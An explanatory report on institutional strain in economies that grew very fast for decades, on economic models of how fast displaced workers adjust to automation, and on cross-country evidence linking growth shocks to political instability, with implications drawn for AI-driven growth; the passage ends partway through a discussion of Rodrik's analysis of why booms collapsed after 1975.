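# Institutional strain in economies that grew very fast for decades, and what it suggests about AI-driven growth

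## Which economies grew very fast for decades, and what strain means

Sustained rapid growth means that output grows by an average of about 7 percent a year or more for at least 25 years. No economy had done this before 1950, and only 13 had by 2008, nine of them in East Asia. Growth at that pace can cause institutional strain, the gap that opens when the way people work and live changes faster than laws, agencies, safety nets and politics adjust.

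These 13 economies are relevant to artificial intelligence because they provide the longest record of how very fast growth affects workers, incomes, governments and regulators. Some forecasters expect AI to speed up growth in rich countries too, and a few expect explosive growth, in which world output grows about 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate.

### The thirteen economies

The list comes from the Commission on Growth and Development's *The Growth Report* of 2008. The Commission included 19 political, business and central-bank leaders, mostly from developing countries, and the Nobel laureates Michael Spence and Robert Solow. The report gives the dates of each economy's fast period and its income per person at the start of the period and in 2005, in US dollars at 2000 prices. Output grew at least 7 percent a year on average in every period shown.

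| Economy | Fast period | Income per person at the start | Income per person in 2005 | Yearly growth of income per person, start to 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 1960–2005 | $210 | $3,800 | 6.6% |
| Brazil | 1950–1980 | $960 | $4,000 | 2.6% |
| China | 1961–2005 | $105 | $1,400 | 6.1% |
| Hong Kong | 1960–1997 | $3,100 | $29,900 | 5.2% |
| Indonesia | 1966–1997 | $200 | $900 | 3.9% |
| Japan | 1950–1983 | $3,500 | $39,600 | 4.5% |
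| Korea | 1960–2001 | $1,100 | $13,200 | 5.7% |
| Malaysia | 1967–1997 | $790 | $4,400 | 4.6% |
| Malta | 1963–1994 | $1,100 | $9,600 | 5.3% |
| Oman | 1960–1999 | $950 | $9,000 | 5.1% |
| Singapore | 1967–2002 | $2,200 | $25,400 | 6.6% |
| Taiwan | 1965–2002 | $1,500 | $16,400 | 6.2% |
| Thailand | 1960–1997 | $330 | $2,400 | 4.5% |

The last column gives the constant yearly growth rate that would turn the first income figure into the second. It is below 7 percent for every economy, partly because populations grew along with output and partly because 11 of the 13 fast periods ended before 2005. Brazil's 2.6 percent averages three decades of rapid growth with a quarter-century of very little.

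The Commission used 7 percent a year as a floor and gave no separate output rate for each period. Botswana's output grew by almost 9 percent a year from 1960 to 2005, according to *Policy and Institutional Dynamics of Sustained Development in Botswana*, a paper written for the Commission. China's grew by 7.7 percent a year from 1960 to 2006, but that average covers two very different periods. Growth was 9.8 percent a year after 1980, which implies only about 5 percent a year in the two decades before. Income per person grew by 7.1 percent a year in Korea between 1965 and 1990, compared with 2.4 percent in the high-income economies, according to World Bank data in *Economic Growth in East Asia*.

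The 13 also had different outcomes. Hong Kong, Japan, Korea, Malta, Singapore and Taiwan kept growing until they reached high incomes. Brazil borrowed heavily after the 1973 oil shock, fell into a debt and inflation crisis when dollar interest rates jumped after 1979, and needed more than a decade to get out of it.

### What 7 percent does over time

An economy growing at a yearly rate g multiplies its output by (1 + g)^t over t years. Output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. At 7 percent growth, output doubles in about ten years and rises 5.4-fold in 25. At 10 percent, it doubles in about seven years and rises almost 11-fold in 25. At 2 percent, it doubles in 35 years and rises only 64 percent in 25.

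Over a 40-year career, output grows 15-fold at 7 percent annual growth and a little more than doubles at 2 percent. If a government needs five years to draft, pass and enforce a rule, an economy growing at 7 percent a year will be 40 percent larger by the time the rule takes effect, compared with 10 percent larger at 2 percent. Output is only a crude measure of how many factories, loans or building sites an inspector has to cover, but its growth helps explain why a process that works tolerably at 2 percent might fail at 7.

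### Catch-up growth and frontier growth

All 13 cases were catch-up growth, in which a poorer economy grows fast by adopting technology already in use elsewhere. Frontier growth, in the most advanced economies, depends on new technology. The Commission on Growth and Development put the long-run growth rate of the industrialized countries at about 2 percent a year per person and said they cannot reach 7 percent, because inventing a technique takes longer than learning one. Osaka's textile firms overtook Lancashire's mills by borrowing British designs and improving them. Sony beat the American company RCA in small radios using technology licensed from it.

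Catch-up economies also had two advantages that rich countries mostly lack. One was underused labor. In the economist Arthur Lewis's model, farms have so many workers that one can leave for a factory with almost no loss to the harvest, so total output rises by nearly everything that worker makes there. The other was a world market so large that small exporters could expand without driving down their own prices. Hong Kong, Korea, Singapore and Taiwan together raised their manufactured exports from $4.6 billion in 1962 to $715 billion in 2004, in constant dollars.

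A government that is catching up can look abroad for a pension law or a banking rule as well as for a production line. The Commission counted institutions such as the separation of powers among the ideas that one country can take from another, and Chinese reformers invited foreign experts to explain how market economies work. A country at the frontier has fewer models to copy, so if its growth sped up it would have to write more of its own rules.

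### The usual account, and the quarrel over industrial policy

Most explanations of the East Asian cases include the same factors. Firms exported manufactured goods, which taught them foreign techniques and exposed them to foreign competition. Savings were high, and investment was at least a quarter of national income. Workers moved from farms to factories and cities. Small agencies with well-qualified staff, such as Korea's Economic Planning Board and Singapore's Economic Development Board, coordinated policy. These agencies had direct access to the top of government and some protection from daily politics.

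Economists still argue about how much credit the agencies deserve for industrial policy, in which government promotes particular industries. The World Bank's *The East Asian Miracle* (Page, Birdsall, Campos and colleagues, 1993) credited the region's growth to sound macroeconomic management, schooling, broadly shared gains and general support for exporters. It concluded that backing chosen industries had mostly failed to raise productivity. Critics such as Dani Rodrik and Alice Amsden replied that the book described heavy state intervention at length and then attributed the results to markets.

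Two articles in the same 2025 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* continue the dispute. Cherif and Hasanov (2025), in *Industrial Policy, Asian Miracle Style*, argue that a specific type of industrial policy was the key to the miracle. Governments pushed domestic firms to export sophisticated products, kept domestic competition fierce, and held firms to account for the help they received. A leading agency with a mandate to develop advanced industries ran the effort. Cherif and Hasanov regard this as a blueprint for other countries. Birdsall (2025), in *The World Bank's East Asian Miracle*, accepts that the 1993 book she helped to write leaned too far toward market explanations, but she does not think it was clearly wrong to warn most developing countries against industrial policy. In her view, such policy needs stable public finances and officials who do not sell favors, and she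 sees little sign that governance has improved across the world since 1993.

The harder disagreement is over whether other countries can build such agencies. The evidence on whether industrial policy worked in Korea has moved toward Cherif and Hasanov's view. Birdsall herself cites research by Nathan Lane that judges Korea's drive into heavy and chemical industry a success. Her caution about whether the policy would work elsewhere holds up better. She also cites a study by Philipp Barteska and Jay Euijung Lee, which found that the effect in Korea depended entirely on the capacity of the bureaucracy. The Commission had already objected in 2008 that many countries that failed to grow had tried industrial policy too.

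Both articles describe unusually capable states, and for the study of strain this agreement matters more than their dispute. If they are right, the East Asian record mostly shows how rapid growth turned out under governments better equipped than most to handle it.

### Four kinds of strain

Labor dislocation is involuntary job loss, or a forced change of job, place or occupation, caused by economic change. Farming employed 40 percent of Malaysia's workers in 1975 and only about 15 percent by 2000, according to the Commission on Growth and Development, but many of those who left the land presumably did so for better pay, and such voluntary moves are not dislocation. The Commission urged governments to protect people rather than jobs, through unemployment insurance, retraining and continued health care. It advised governments that could not afford much of that to slow their reforms so that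 jobs did not disappear faster than new ones appeared.

Inequality is harder to link to fast growth. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all incomes are equal, to 1, when one person has everything. The Commission thought income gaps naturally tend to widen in the early stages of growth. Page and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared growth per person from 1965 to 1989 with the ratio between the income shares of the richest and poorest fifths of the population. Every economy that combined growth above 4 percent with a ratio below 10 was in East Asia, though Malaysia's ratio was above 15. Land reform and mass schooling probably explain part of the difference. Poverty can fall quickly even while the gap between rich and poor grows.

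Governments in several of these economies relied on performance legitimacy, meaning that the public accepted them because they delivered results, above all rising incomes. A government loses political legitimacy when the public withdraws that acceptance, whether because growth stops or because people come to think that others are taking the gains. In Birdsall's retelling of the 1993 book, leaders spread the benefits of growth partly because they felt insecure. Japan had lost a war, and other governments faced communist movements at home or a hostile neighbor, so leaders gave out land, built public housing and paid for schools. The Commission warned that where governments let income gaps widen, protest and even violent conflict could put growth at risk.

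Regulatory lag is the time between the first documented harm from an activity and an enforced rule that reduces it. Some lag is normal at any rate of growth, because institutions tend to appear after the need for them. The Commission noted that land registries appear only after land has become scarce. Fast growth makes such needs arise sooner, but it doesn't necessarily make institutions respond faster. The Commission's main example was pollution, which governments often neglected in the early stages of growth. It called this neglect a mistake that is "extremely expensive to fix in the future."

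The four kinds of strain reinforce one another. For example, the Commission thinks displaced workers who get no help will look for ways to slow the economy down, which turns a labor problem into a political one.

### What the list leaves out

An economy had to grow fast for 25 years to get onto the Commission's list, which creates a selection problem. If strain ended a country's growth in the twelfth year, through a revolution, a civil war or a banking collapse, that country would not qualify, so the list favors countries whose institutions held. Anyone who studied only the 13 economies on it would conclude that societies generally cope with rapid growth, even if half of all fast growers had broken down.

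The Bretton Woods Project's *Everything old is new again* (2008) soon criticized the Commission's narrow sample, pointing out that it had chosen to study only the 13. The same article reported a study by the International Monetary Fund economists Berg, Ostry and Zettelmeyer, which found that longer spells of growth went with more equal incomes, democratic institutions, exporting and stable prices. If more equal countries keep growing longer, a list of long growers will contain too many of them. The low inequality that Page and colleagues admired may therefore be partly a result of choosing economies that had already succeeded.

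On this list, the fast periods of Hong Kong, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand all end in 1997, the year of the Asian financial crisis, and Brazil's ends with its debt crisis. But by then each had grown fast for at least 30 years.

Requiring fewer years of fast growth brings in other countries. Werker (2013), in *Learning from double-digit growth experiences*, found 33 episodes since 1960 in which an economy grew by at least 10 percent a year for eight years or more. Many were in countries outside the 13, such as Gabon, Jordan, Kazakhstan and Equatorial Guinea, and oil or recovery from war drove a good number of them. Widening the sample corrects for survivorship bias, but it also mixes in growth that is a poor match for East Asian industrialization.

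Iran is the most instructive of the additions. Its episode lasted from 1965 to 1976, long enough for output to nearly triple at 10 percent growth a year, and Werker lists oil and political stability as the drivers. The revolution came in 1979. By the Commission's figures, Iran's income per person grew only 1.8 percent a year from 1965 to 2006, slower than in the rich countries it had seemed to be catching up with.

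Ethiopia began growing quickly around 2004, too late to pass a 25-year test. Its government used tax incentives to promote light manufacturing in a special export zone, with advice from Justin Lin, the World Bank's chief economist from 2008 to 2012. Birdsall recounts that Lin kept advising the government until the political transition of 2018, when Abiy Ahmed became prime minister.

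## Models of how fast workers can adjust to change

Formal models can show why speed itself might hurt people, which a list of fast-growing countries cannot, because an economist can fix the end point of a change and vary only the time it takes to get there. Even if a new technology eventually raises everyone's income, the clerks and welders it replaces first have to find other jobs. If their wages fall faster than they can move, they may get poorer for years while the economy grows. Economists who model this process mostly agree that it can justify a temporary policy to slow the change, but they disagree about how quickly workers move and whether slowing the technology would help by itself.

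### How long workers stay in disrupted jobs

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models the economy as a set of islands, each representing a type of job or a segment of an industry. Wages start out equal everywhere. Then a technology arrives that can do the work of some islands, and its cost falls every year. Employers there will not pay a worker more than the technology would cost, so wages on those islands fall with its cost. Wages elsewhere rise because the economy as a whole produces more cheaply. Trade works the same way in the model, with a foreign supplier in place of the technology.

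Workers on a disrupted island get a chance to leave at a constant yearly rate, which stands for the time they need to find a vacancy or learn another trade. The share of the original workers still there after t years is then

share remaining = e^(-rate × t)

The half-life, or the number of years until half of the workers have left, is roughly 70 divided by the percentage that leave each year, the same shortcut used for doubling times.

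Nobody observes this leaving rate directly, so Lehr and Restrepo infer it from how much of the fall in a job's wages its initial workers suffered. Americans who worked in routine jobs in 1985 (clerical, sales, production and transport work) had 16 percent slower wage growth by 2007 than similar workers in other jobs. That was about 70 percent of the total relative fall in routine wages. If they had moved out quickly, they would have escaped most of the fall, and a leaving rate of 2.7 percent a year reproduces their loss. For competition from Chinese imports, Lehr and Restrepo get a rate of 1.8 percent a year by matching a finding by David Autor and colleagues that exposed workers lost the equivalent of half a year's earnings between 1992 and 2007.

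Lehr and Restrepo's other case is Colombia, which cut its tariffs sharply between 1990 and 1992. The evidence there is more limited because they had no data following individual workers and relied on an estimate that each 10-point tariff cut lowered an industry's wage premium by 1 percent.

| Disruption | Share leaving each year | Half-life | Still there after 10 years | Still there after 20 years |
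|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of US routine jobs, from the mid-1980s | 2.7% | 26 years | 76% | 58% |
| Chinese import competition in the US, from 1991 | 1.8% | 39 years | 84% | 70% |
| Colombia's tariff cuts, from 1990 | about 3% | 23 years | 74% | 55% |

These half-lives cover only people who switch during their careers. Lehr and Restrepo also assume that 2 percent of workers retire each year and that their successors start in undisrupted jobs. Including retirement shortens the half-lives to about 15, 18 and 14 years, so it accounts for roughly half of the adjustment.

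Malaysia, one of the fast growers, allows a rough comparison. Farming's share of its workers fell by 3.9 percent a year between 1975 and 2000, a rate that halves the share in 18 years. That rate reflects retirement, job changes (many of them voluntary) and a growing workforce. Still, when retirement is included for both countries, farming's share fell no faster in Malaysia, where the economy grew about 7 percent a year, than Americans left routine work in Lehr and Restrepo's paper.

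### Why a temporary tax can help when slower technology does not

In the model, a tax on the new technology raises the wage of everyone still competing with it. The cost of the machine sets that wage, so a 10 percent tax on the machine makes the wage 10 percent higher than it would otherwise be. The government divides the revenue equally.

Lehr and Restrepo derive a formula for the best tax on the technology in each year. The tax is higher when the total wages of workers still in disrupted jobs are large relative to spending on the technology, when an extra dollar is worth much more to those workers than to the average household, and when using the technology lowers their wages sharply. As workers leave these jobs, the tax helps fewer of the people it is meant for, and in the long run the formula gives a tax of zero.

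Lehr and Restrepo calculate that, if everyone's welfare counts equally, the best policy would have been a tax of 7.5 to 10 percent on automation technology from 1985 to 1995 and of 5 to 10 percent on Chinese imports from 1991 to 2000. In the version with the quickest phase-out, the tax falls to about 1 percent by 2020 for automation and by 2005 for imports. If households can save, the best policy is to hold the technology back almost completely for four or five years, which in effect announces it in advance so that people can put money aside.

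In the model without a tax, the expected wages of workers who began in disrupted routine jobs are 12 percent lower by 2000 and recover only by 2025. These workers end up 1 to 3 percent worse off over their lifetimes, while everyone else gains 8 percent. The tax turns that loss into a gain of up to 1 percent and reduces the other workers' gain by 1 to 2 percentage points.

Lehr and Restrepo find that slower technological progress would not have made the United States better off. When they halve the pace of advance and leave out the tax, welfare falls by 0.42 percent for routine automation and by 0.05 percent for Chinese imports. A small tax wastes very little because it discourages only those uses of machines that were barely cheaper than a worker, and the government keeps the revenue. Slower progress makes every use of machines more expensive and raises no revenue. With the best taxes already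 in place, faster progress always raises welfare in the model, since the government could use taxes to imitate slower progress.

This result comes from a calculation about two American episodes and does not hold everywhere. In the theory behind it, slower progress can help if workers move slowly, the gap in living standards is wide, and the technology improves quickly at first. The result might therefore be different for a technology that arrived much faster than industrial robots did.

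The case for a tax also depends on governments being unable to tell who has lost out, because if they could pay displaced workers directly, they would have no reason to tax the technology. Lehr and Restrepo argue that in practice governments mostly can't. They cite an estimate that payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US program for workers displaced by imports, rose by less than one cent for each dollar of labor income lost to trade. Broader benefits reach many people who were never displaced, so in the model, the best policy raises income tax rates by only about 1 point to fund more of them. This objection to broad benefits is weaker for routine work than for Chinese imports, because the disrupted routine jobs made up about 28 percent of employment in 1985, while imports disrupted 1.6 percent of the workforce.

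Colombia is the case where Lehr and Restrepo judge that the government moved too fast. It cut average effective tariffs, which include other import barriers, by 45 percentage points in two years. The best path in their model would still have kept a quarter of the original protection in 2000. The actual speed would have been justified only if workers had left the affected jobs at 20 percent a year, a rate at which half leave within about three and a half years.

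However, the Colombian government had first planned a gradual reform. It hurried because officials doubted that a slow reform would persuade firms to restructure, and because a change in the political climate might have stopped one halfway. Lehr and Restrepo report those reasons, but their model leaves out politics. Their verdict therefore assumes that Colombia could have completed a slow reform.

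### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Lehr and Restrepo justify their tax by concern for people who have lost income. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find a reason to slow automation even for a government that puts no weight on equality.

Displaced workers lose income at once and recover part of it later, after they find other work. Many would like to borrow against that later income but cannot. Firms use the market interest rate to weigh the early costs of automating against the later gains. At the 2 percent rate in Beraja and Zorzi's calibration, a firm treats $100 today as worth the same as about $122 in ten years. A worker who is behind on the rent may well prefer $100 today to $200 in ten years. Delaying some automation gives displaced workers more income when they need it most, in exchange for less later. Firms have no reason to take this into account, so they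 automate too quickly.

In the simple version of the model, the government can use this gap to make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off. To do this, it has to tax automation and discourage some displaced workers from moving to new jobs, because newcomers push down wages in the jobs they enter. Beraja and Zorzi leave the second policy out of their realistic version because labor market programs have a mixed record. Without it, helping displaced workers makes someone else worse off.

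Beraja and Zorzi fit that version to the United States from 1980. Automation covers half the distance to its final level in 16 years if the government does nothing, and in 22 years under the best policy. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to roughly 7 percent over ten years and is close to zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of a permanent 0.80 percent rise in consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is 0.20 percent, down from 4 percent in their working paper two years earlier, which suggests that the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

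Cash would be an expensive alternative. Giving displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost the government about $19,000 per worker, or roughly $1.1 trillion in total. On the same basis, Trade Adjustment Assistance was worth $27.6 billion.

Beraja and Zorzi acknowledge that their argument is weaker when displaced workers have savings. Industrial robots, automated cashiers and driverless vehicles tend to replace low- and middle-income workers, many of whom live from paycheck to paycheck. AI that handles language tends to affect skilled, better-paid people, who can borrow more easily. Yet when Beraja and Zorzi assume that households have less cash on hand, the overall gain rises only from 0.20 to 0.24 percent, so savings affect the gain in their model less than one might expect. The pace of the shock seems to matter too, since they report larger gains if the wage gap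 between automated and other jobs opens faster than it did in the American data.

### A retraining queue that some people leave for good

In both of these models, the labor market eventually recovers. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) drops that assumption and allows some displaced workers to give up on work permanently. It varies how quickly firms adopt a technology but keeps the final share of automated jobs the same.

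Adoption follows an S-curve in his model. It starts slowly, moves fastest at the halfway point and then levels off. If a is the fraction of the way to the end point, the share of workers displaced in a given year is

yearly displacement = final share automated × speed × a × (1 − a)

The product a × (1 − a) is largest when a is one half, where it equals one quarter. That gives

peak yearly displacement = final share automated × speed ÷ 4

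Suppose that firms eventually automate 30 percent of jobs. At a speed of 0.2, displacement peaks at 0.30 × 0.2 ÷ 4, or 1.5 percent of workers a year, and adoption takes about 22 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level. At a speed of 1.0, displacement peaks at 7.5 percent of workers a year, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes a little over four years. The total number of displaced workers is the same in both cases.

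Those workers enter a pool of people looking for work and retraining. Each year a fraction of the pool, which Levy Yeyati treats as the economy's retraining capacity, moves into work that AI cannot do. Others stop looking and never return. More people give up when workers enter the pool faster than they move into new work, and when wages have fallen in the jobs they are training for. Fast adoption has both effects, because it fills the pool quickly and then sends many retrained people into the same occupations, which lowers wages there.

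Levy Yeyati compares adoption speeds of 0.15 and 1.0 in an economy that eventually automates 35 percent of jobs. Labor force participation, the share of working-age people who have a job or are looking for one, settles at 93.2 percent of its starting level on the slow path and 85.3 percent on the fast one. Wages in the remaining jobs are lower on the fast path for about 33 years and higher after that, because fewer people are left to compete for them. Long-run wages alone would therefore make fast adoption look good for workers. Levy Yeyati calculates that the best speed is 0.36, and he argues that firms left to themselves will go faster, because no firm bears the losses from the crowding it causes or from the people who give up looking for work.

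In these equations, a fixed fraction of the pool retrains each year, so more people retrain as the pool grows, and crowding does harm only by discouraging people. Fast automation would do more harm if the number of retraining places were capped. In an economy that can retrain at most 2 percent of its workers a year and will automate 30 percent of its jobs, no queue forms at a speed of 0.2, because displacement peaks at 1.5 percent a year. At a speed of 1.0, a backlog of about 15 percent of all workers builds up in around five years and takes almost nine more to clear. Sudden mass layoffs, such as those from Chinese state firms in the 1990s, are probably closer to this example than to the slow decline of routine work in the United States.

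Levy Yeyati's charts use assumptions that make fast adoption look more harmful, which is a reason to treat the size of his results with caution. They set the market speed at 0.90, which he labels illustrative. His own estimate of how quickly firms are adopting AI is 0.3 to 0.6, a range that already contains the best speed of 0.36. The charts also use a retraining capacity of 20 percent a year, the bottom of his plausible range of 20 to 50 percent, and the strongest wage response in his range.

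He proposes choosing the social cost of permanent exit so that the model reproduces the gap between the market's speed and the best speed, but that gap is what the model is supposed to estimate. Slowing down also prevents only a modest share of permanent exits, since about 11 percent of working-age people drop out for good even at the best speed, compared with about 15 percent at a speed of 1.0.

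His point about policy depends less on these numbers. He calls retraining capacity and adoption speed complements, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. A country that retrains people quickly can absorb a larger wave of displacement before many of them give up, so its best adoption speed is higher. A government that can't retrain many people should want slower adoption, and can allow faster adoption as its capacity grows. Training places that exist before displacement peaks also do far more good than places added in response, because people give up at the highest rate when crowding is worst. Firms can ease the pressure by retraining their own staff. If they retrained half of the workers they displaced, the peak in the example above would fall from 7.5 percent to 3.75 percent.

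### Where the models disagree

| | Lehr and Restrepo | Beraja and Zorzi | Levy Yeyati |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to workers first | Wages fall in the old job | Wages fall, and those who switch face a short spell without work and an 18% loss of productivity | The job ends |
| How fast they move | 1.8–3% a year | 10% of all workers change occupation in a normal year | 20% of those in the retraining pool each year |
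| Implied half-life | 23–39 years | About 7 years, if every move were out of a disrupted job | About 3.5 years |
| Who never recovers | Nobody, in the long run | Nobody, once new generations replace the old | People who give up looking |
| Policy | A temporary tax, but no slower invention | A temporary tax that slows adoption | More retraining, and slower adoption where retraining is weak |

Much of the gap in moving rates comes from measuring different things. Beraja and Zorzi's 10 percent counts every change of occupation, including moves into jobs that firms are automating. Levy Yeyati's 20 percent applies only to people who have already lost their jobs and are looking for new ones. Lehr and Restrepo's 2.7 percent covers everyone who was in a disrupted job at the start, and most of them keep that job at a falling wage. Their rate is the most closely tied to what happened to particular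 workers, because it comes from earnings that researchers tracked for two decades. It may be too low for a technology that eliminates jobs outright, since people who have been laid off have to move.

Even if workers move faster, rapid change may still be harmful. With a moving rate of 20 percent a year, Lehr and Restrepo would have approved of Colombia's rapid reform. Levy Yeyati uses the same rate and still finds that fast adoption does lasting damage, because some displaced workers leave the labor force permanently. Slowing technology mostly postpones the gains if everyone eventually finds a place, but if some people never come back, a delay that keeps them in work can be worth more than the lost output. The main empirical question is therefore how many displaced workers leave the labor force for good, and whether more leave when displacement is faster. Levy Yeyati assumes that more do,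 and he leaves the cross-country test to later work.

How much new work appears also matters. Levy Yeyati extends his model so that new kinds of jobs arrive on their own S-curve, while neither Lehr and Restrepo nor Beraja and Zorzi include new kinds of work. In his extension, wages for retrained workers fall only if the number of those workers grows faster than the number of new jobs. An economy that creates work quickly can therefore adopt AI faster without harm, provided it creates enough work in total. He gives no estimates for this version, and the new jobs arrive on a schedule that doesn't depend on automation.

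All three models describe fast disruption rather than fast growth. The difference matters for the East Asian record because, in Levy Yeyati's full wage equation, pay in the remaining jobs falls as more people enter them but rises with total output. He leaves the effect of output out of his main results and says this overstates the case for intervention.

Adding growth back in greatly changes the effect on pay. If firms automate 30 percent of jobs within ten years and every displaced worker finds one of the remaining jobs, pay in those jobs ends up about 10 percent lower when output grows 2 percent a year. When output grows 7 percent a year, pay ends up about 24 percent higher. Both figures assume the wage response Levy Yeyati uses in his charts. An economy in an Asian-style boom could therefore absorb displaced workers on better terms than a slow-growing one, but only if the growth raises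 demand for human work, as it did when farm workers moved into export factories.

In all of these models, the government sets the right tax as soon as the technology arrives, without needing time to notice the harm or draft a rule. A delay would matter because Lehr and Restrepo's taxes are highest in the first decade. The worker-level studies they needed to calculate those taxes came out in 2014 and 2016. By then, in the version with the quickest phase-out, their tax on Chinese imports would have been down to about 1 percent for years. A government that waited for evidence of that quality would have acted after most of the harm was done.

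The models also leave out politics, although Colombia's reformers chose their speed for political reasons. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that about three-quarters of the workers in disrupted routine jobs would still be in those jobs after ten years, but none of the models let these workers vote the government out or block the change.

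## Cross-country statistics on rapid growth and political instability

In *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963), the economist Mancur Olson argued that growth could itself cause upheaval if it was fast enough. This challenged a common belief among American officials that growth keeps poor countries stable and out of communist hands.

Later researchers compared large numbers of countries, though few tested Olson's claim directly. Their evidence that downturns unsettle governments is stronger than their evidence that booms do. They also found that most booms end within about a decade.

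### Why fast growth might destabilize a country

Rapid growth makes some people newly rich and others newly poor, and Olson expected trouble from both. The newly rich have money, but the old elite still holds the offices and the prestige. The newly poor have lost their standing along with their income. Growth also draws people away from the families, castes and guilds that used to support and restrain them, and into cities, where agitators can easily reach a crowd.

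His most surprising claim was that most people can get poorer while average income rises. An essay in The American Interest sets out his reasons. Fast growth requires heavy investment, which leaves less to consume. It often brings inflation, and wages tend to rise later than prices. The gains may also go to a small group. Suppose five households have incomes of 10, 10, 10, 20 and 50, and a few years later they have 9, 9, 9, 23 and 65. Average income has risen by 15 percent, yet three of the five households are 10 percent poorer.

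Most households could plausibly lose income in the first years of a boom, but this could hardly continue through sustained rapid growth without extreme concentration of income. The three poorer households in the example start with 30 percent of all income. If average income grew 6 percent a year and theirs did not grow, their share would fall to about 17 percent after ten years and 7 percent after 25.

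Olson's evidence was a list of cases, including Russia before 1917 and Cuba before Castro. Some of it was poor, such as the rising communist vote in Czechoslovakia in the 1950s, when the Communist Party controlled the elections. But he was careful about scope. He wrote that it would be absurd to explain instability by growth alone, and he left out palace coups, which depend on intrigue inside the army and often change little. He expected his thesis to fit poor countries much better than rich ones, whose institutions had already had to adapt to change. He thought it fit the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand least of all.

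The political scientist Samuel Huntington shifted the argument from incomes to institutions in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). Schools, newspapers and city life give people new wants and draw them into politics. Parties, courts and bureaucracies that can handle their demands take much longer to build. Huntington wrote this as three ratios:

frustration = social mobilization ÷ economic development

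political participation = frustration ÷ opportunities to move up

instability = political participation ÷ strength of political institutions

Economic development is the denominator of the first ratio, so in Huntington's scheme growth calms people by meeting some of their new wants. Instability comes when mobilization rises faster than both growth and institutions can keep up with, which is close to what this report means by institutional strain.

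The sociologist James Davies had argued in 1962 that revolution is most likely when a slump interrupts a long period of growth. Olson thought this was compatible with his own argument, which dealt with causes while Davies's dealt with timing. Albert Hirschman's tunnel effect, in which people tolerate others getting ahead while they expect their own turn, would also delay unrest until growth disappoints them.

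The three accounts predict different patterns in the data. If Olson is right, upheaval should be more common during fast growth. If Davies is right, it should follow the end of a boom. If Huntington is right, it should depend on how strong a country's institutions are.

### Downturns and changes of regime

A correlation between growth and unrest is hard to interpret because unrest also damages growth. Researchers therefore look for changes in growth that politics could not have caused, such as those that follow a drought.

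Burke and Leigh (2010), in *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?*, used rainfall, temperature and world commodity prices in this way for 154 countries between 1963 and 2007. They defined a democratic change as a rise of three points or more within three years on the Polity index, which runs from -10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). They estimated that a recession that cuts growth per person by 6 percentage points raises the chance of such a change in the following year by 8 percentage points, according to Good Authority's *Drought and Democratization* (2010). In the main sample of their web appendix, 118 changes began in 2,897 country-years, or about 4 percent a year, so a recession of that size would roughly triple the risk.

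Their explanation is that protesters lose working time, which costs them less when there is little work. A recession may determine when an autocracy opens up without affecting whether it eventually does.

The appendix also contains the closest thing to a test of Olson's claim. Burke and Leigh separated years in which growth was faster than the year before from years in which it was slower. In the slower years, each point of lost growth raised the chance of democratic change by about 2.4 points, an estimate that is barely significant by a loose standard. In the faster years, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. This is weak evidence against Olson, because the margin of error is about 2 points in either direction for each point of growth, so the true effect could still be large. The weather and price data predict growth poorly once the years are split, and the difference between the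 two estimates could be due to chance.

The commodity-price data, used alone, show no effect on democratic change either. The result comes from the weather, and so probably from farming.

*Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) found that in sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2004, a temporary 1 percent fall in income raised the chance of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.6 percent a year. Madagascar, Mali and Mozambique all moved toward free elections or a multiparty constitution after droughts. But in countries where farming was a small share of output, 18 percent on average, low rainfall had no significant effect on either income or democracy. Neither group of countries closely resembles an industrial economy in a boom.

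The evidence on civil war also focuses on Africa and on bad years. In 2004 Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used rainfall data to estimate that, in 41 African countries, a 5-point drop in growth raised the likelihood of conflict the following year by about half. Ciccone later showed that this result depended on how they measured rainfall and disappeared in newer data. In a 2017 review of research on development and social conflict, Ray and Esteban say the common perception that conflict declines as economies grow needs critical examination. Growth can discourage fighting by raising the wages people would give up to fight, but it can also encourage fighting by giving the winners more to seize.

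Over longer periods, richer countries are more democratic on average, but this may not mean that growth eventually brings down autocrats. Brückner and Ciccone note that Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) followed the same countries over time and found that those whose incomes rose faster than others' did not become more democratic as a result. An earlier cause, such as the way a state formed, may have produced both the wealth and the democracy.

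### Why so many booms collapsed after 1975

Huntington's version of the argument has more support, from a study of growth rather than revolutions. In *Where Did All the Growth Go?*, Rodrik (1999) asked why so many economies that had grown well in the 1960s collapsed after the mid-1970s. He had set out the analysis in a 1997 lecture, *Globalization, Social Conflict and Economic Growth*. About 50 countries had raised income per person by at least 3 percent a year from 1960 to 1975, with Gabon the fastest. Only nine kept up that pace afterwards: Botswana, Malta and seven countries in East and Southeast Asia.

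Before the collapse, these countries' growth figures did not show that they were more fragile than the countries that survived. From 1960 to 1973, productivity grew 2.3 percent a year in the Middle East and 1.8 percent in Latin America, compared with 1.3 percent in East Asia.

Rodrik's explanation was that an outside shock, such as the jump in oil prices, forces a society to decide who will bear the loss. In a divided country with weak institutions, each group tries to push the cost onto the others, and the government puts off the cuts and devaluations it needs. He summarized this as

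change in growth = - outside shock × social division ÷ strength of institutions that manage conflict

Because shocks and social division are multiplied together, they do much harm only when both are present. To test this idea on 92 countries, Rodrik combined three measures into one index: how much swings in export and import prices affected national income, how fragmented the population was by ethnicity and language, and how undemocratic the country was. He compared growth in 1975–1989 with growth in 1960–1975, adjusting for region and earlier growth.

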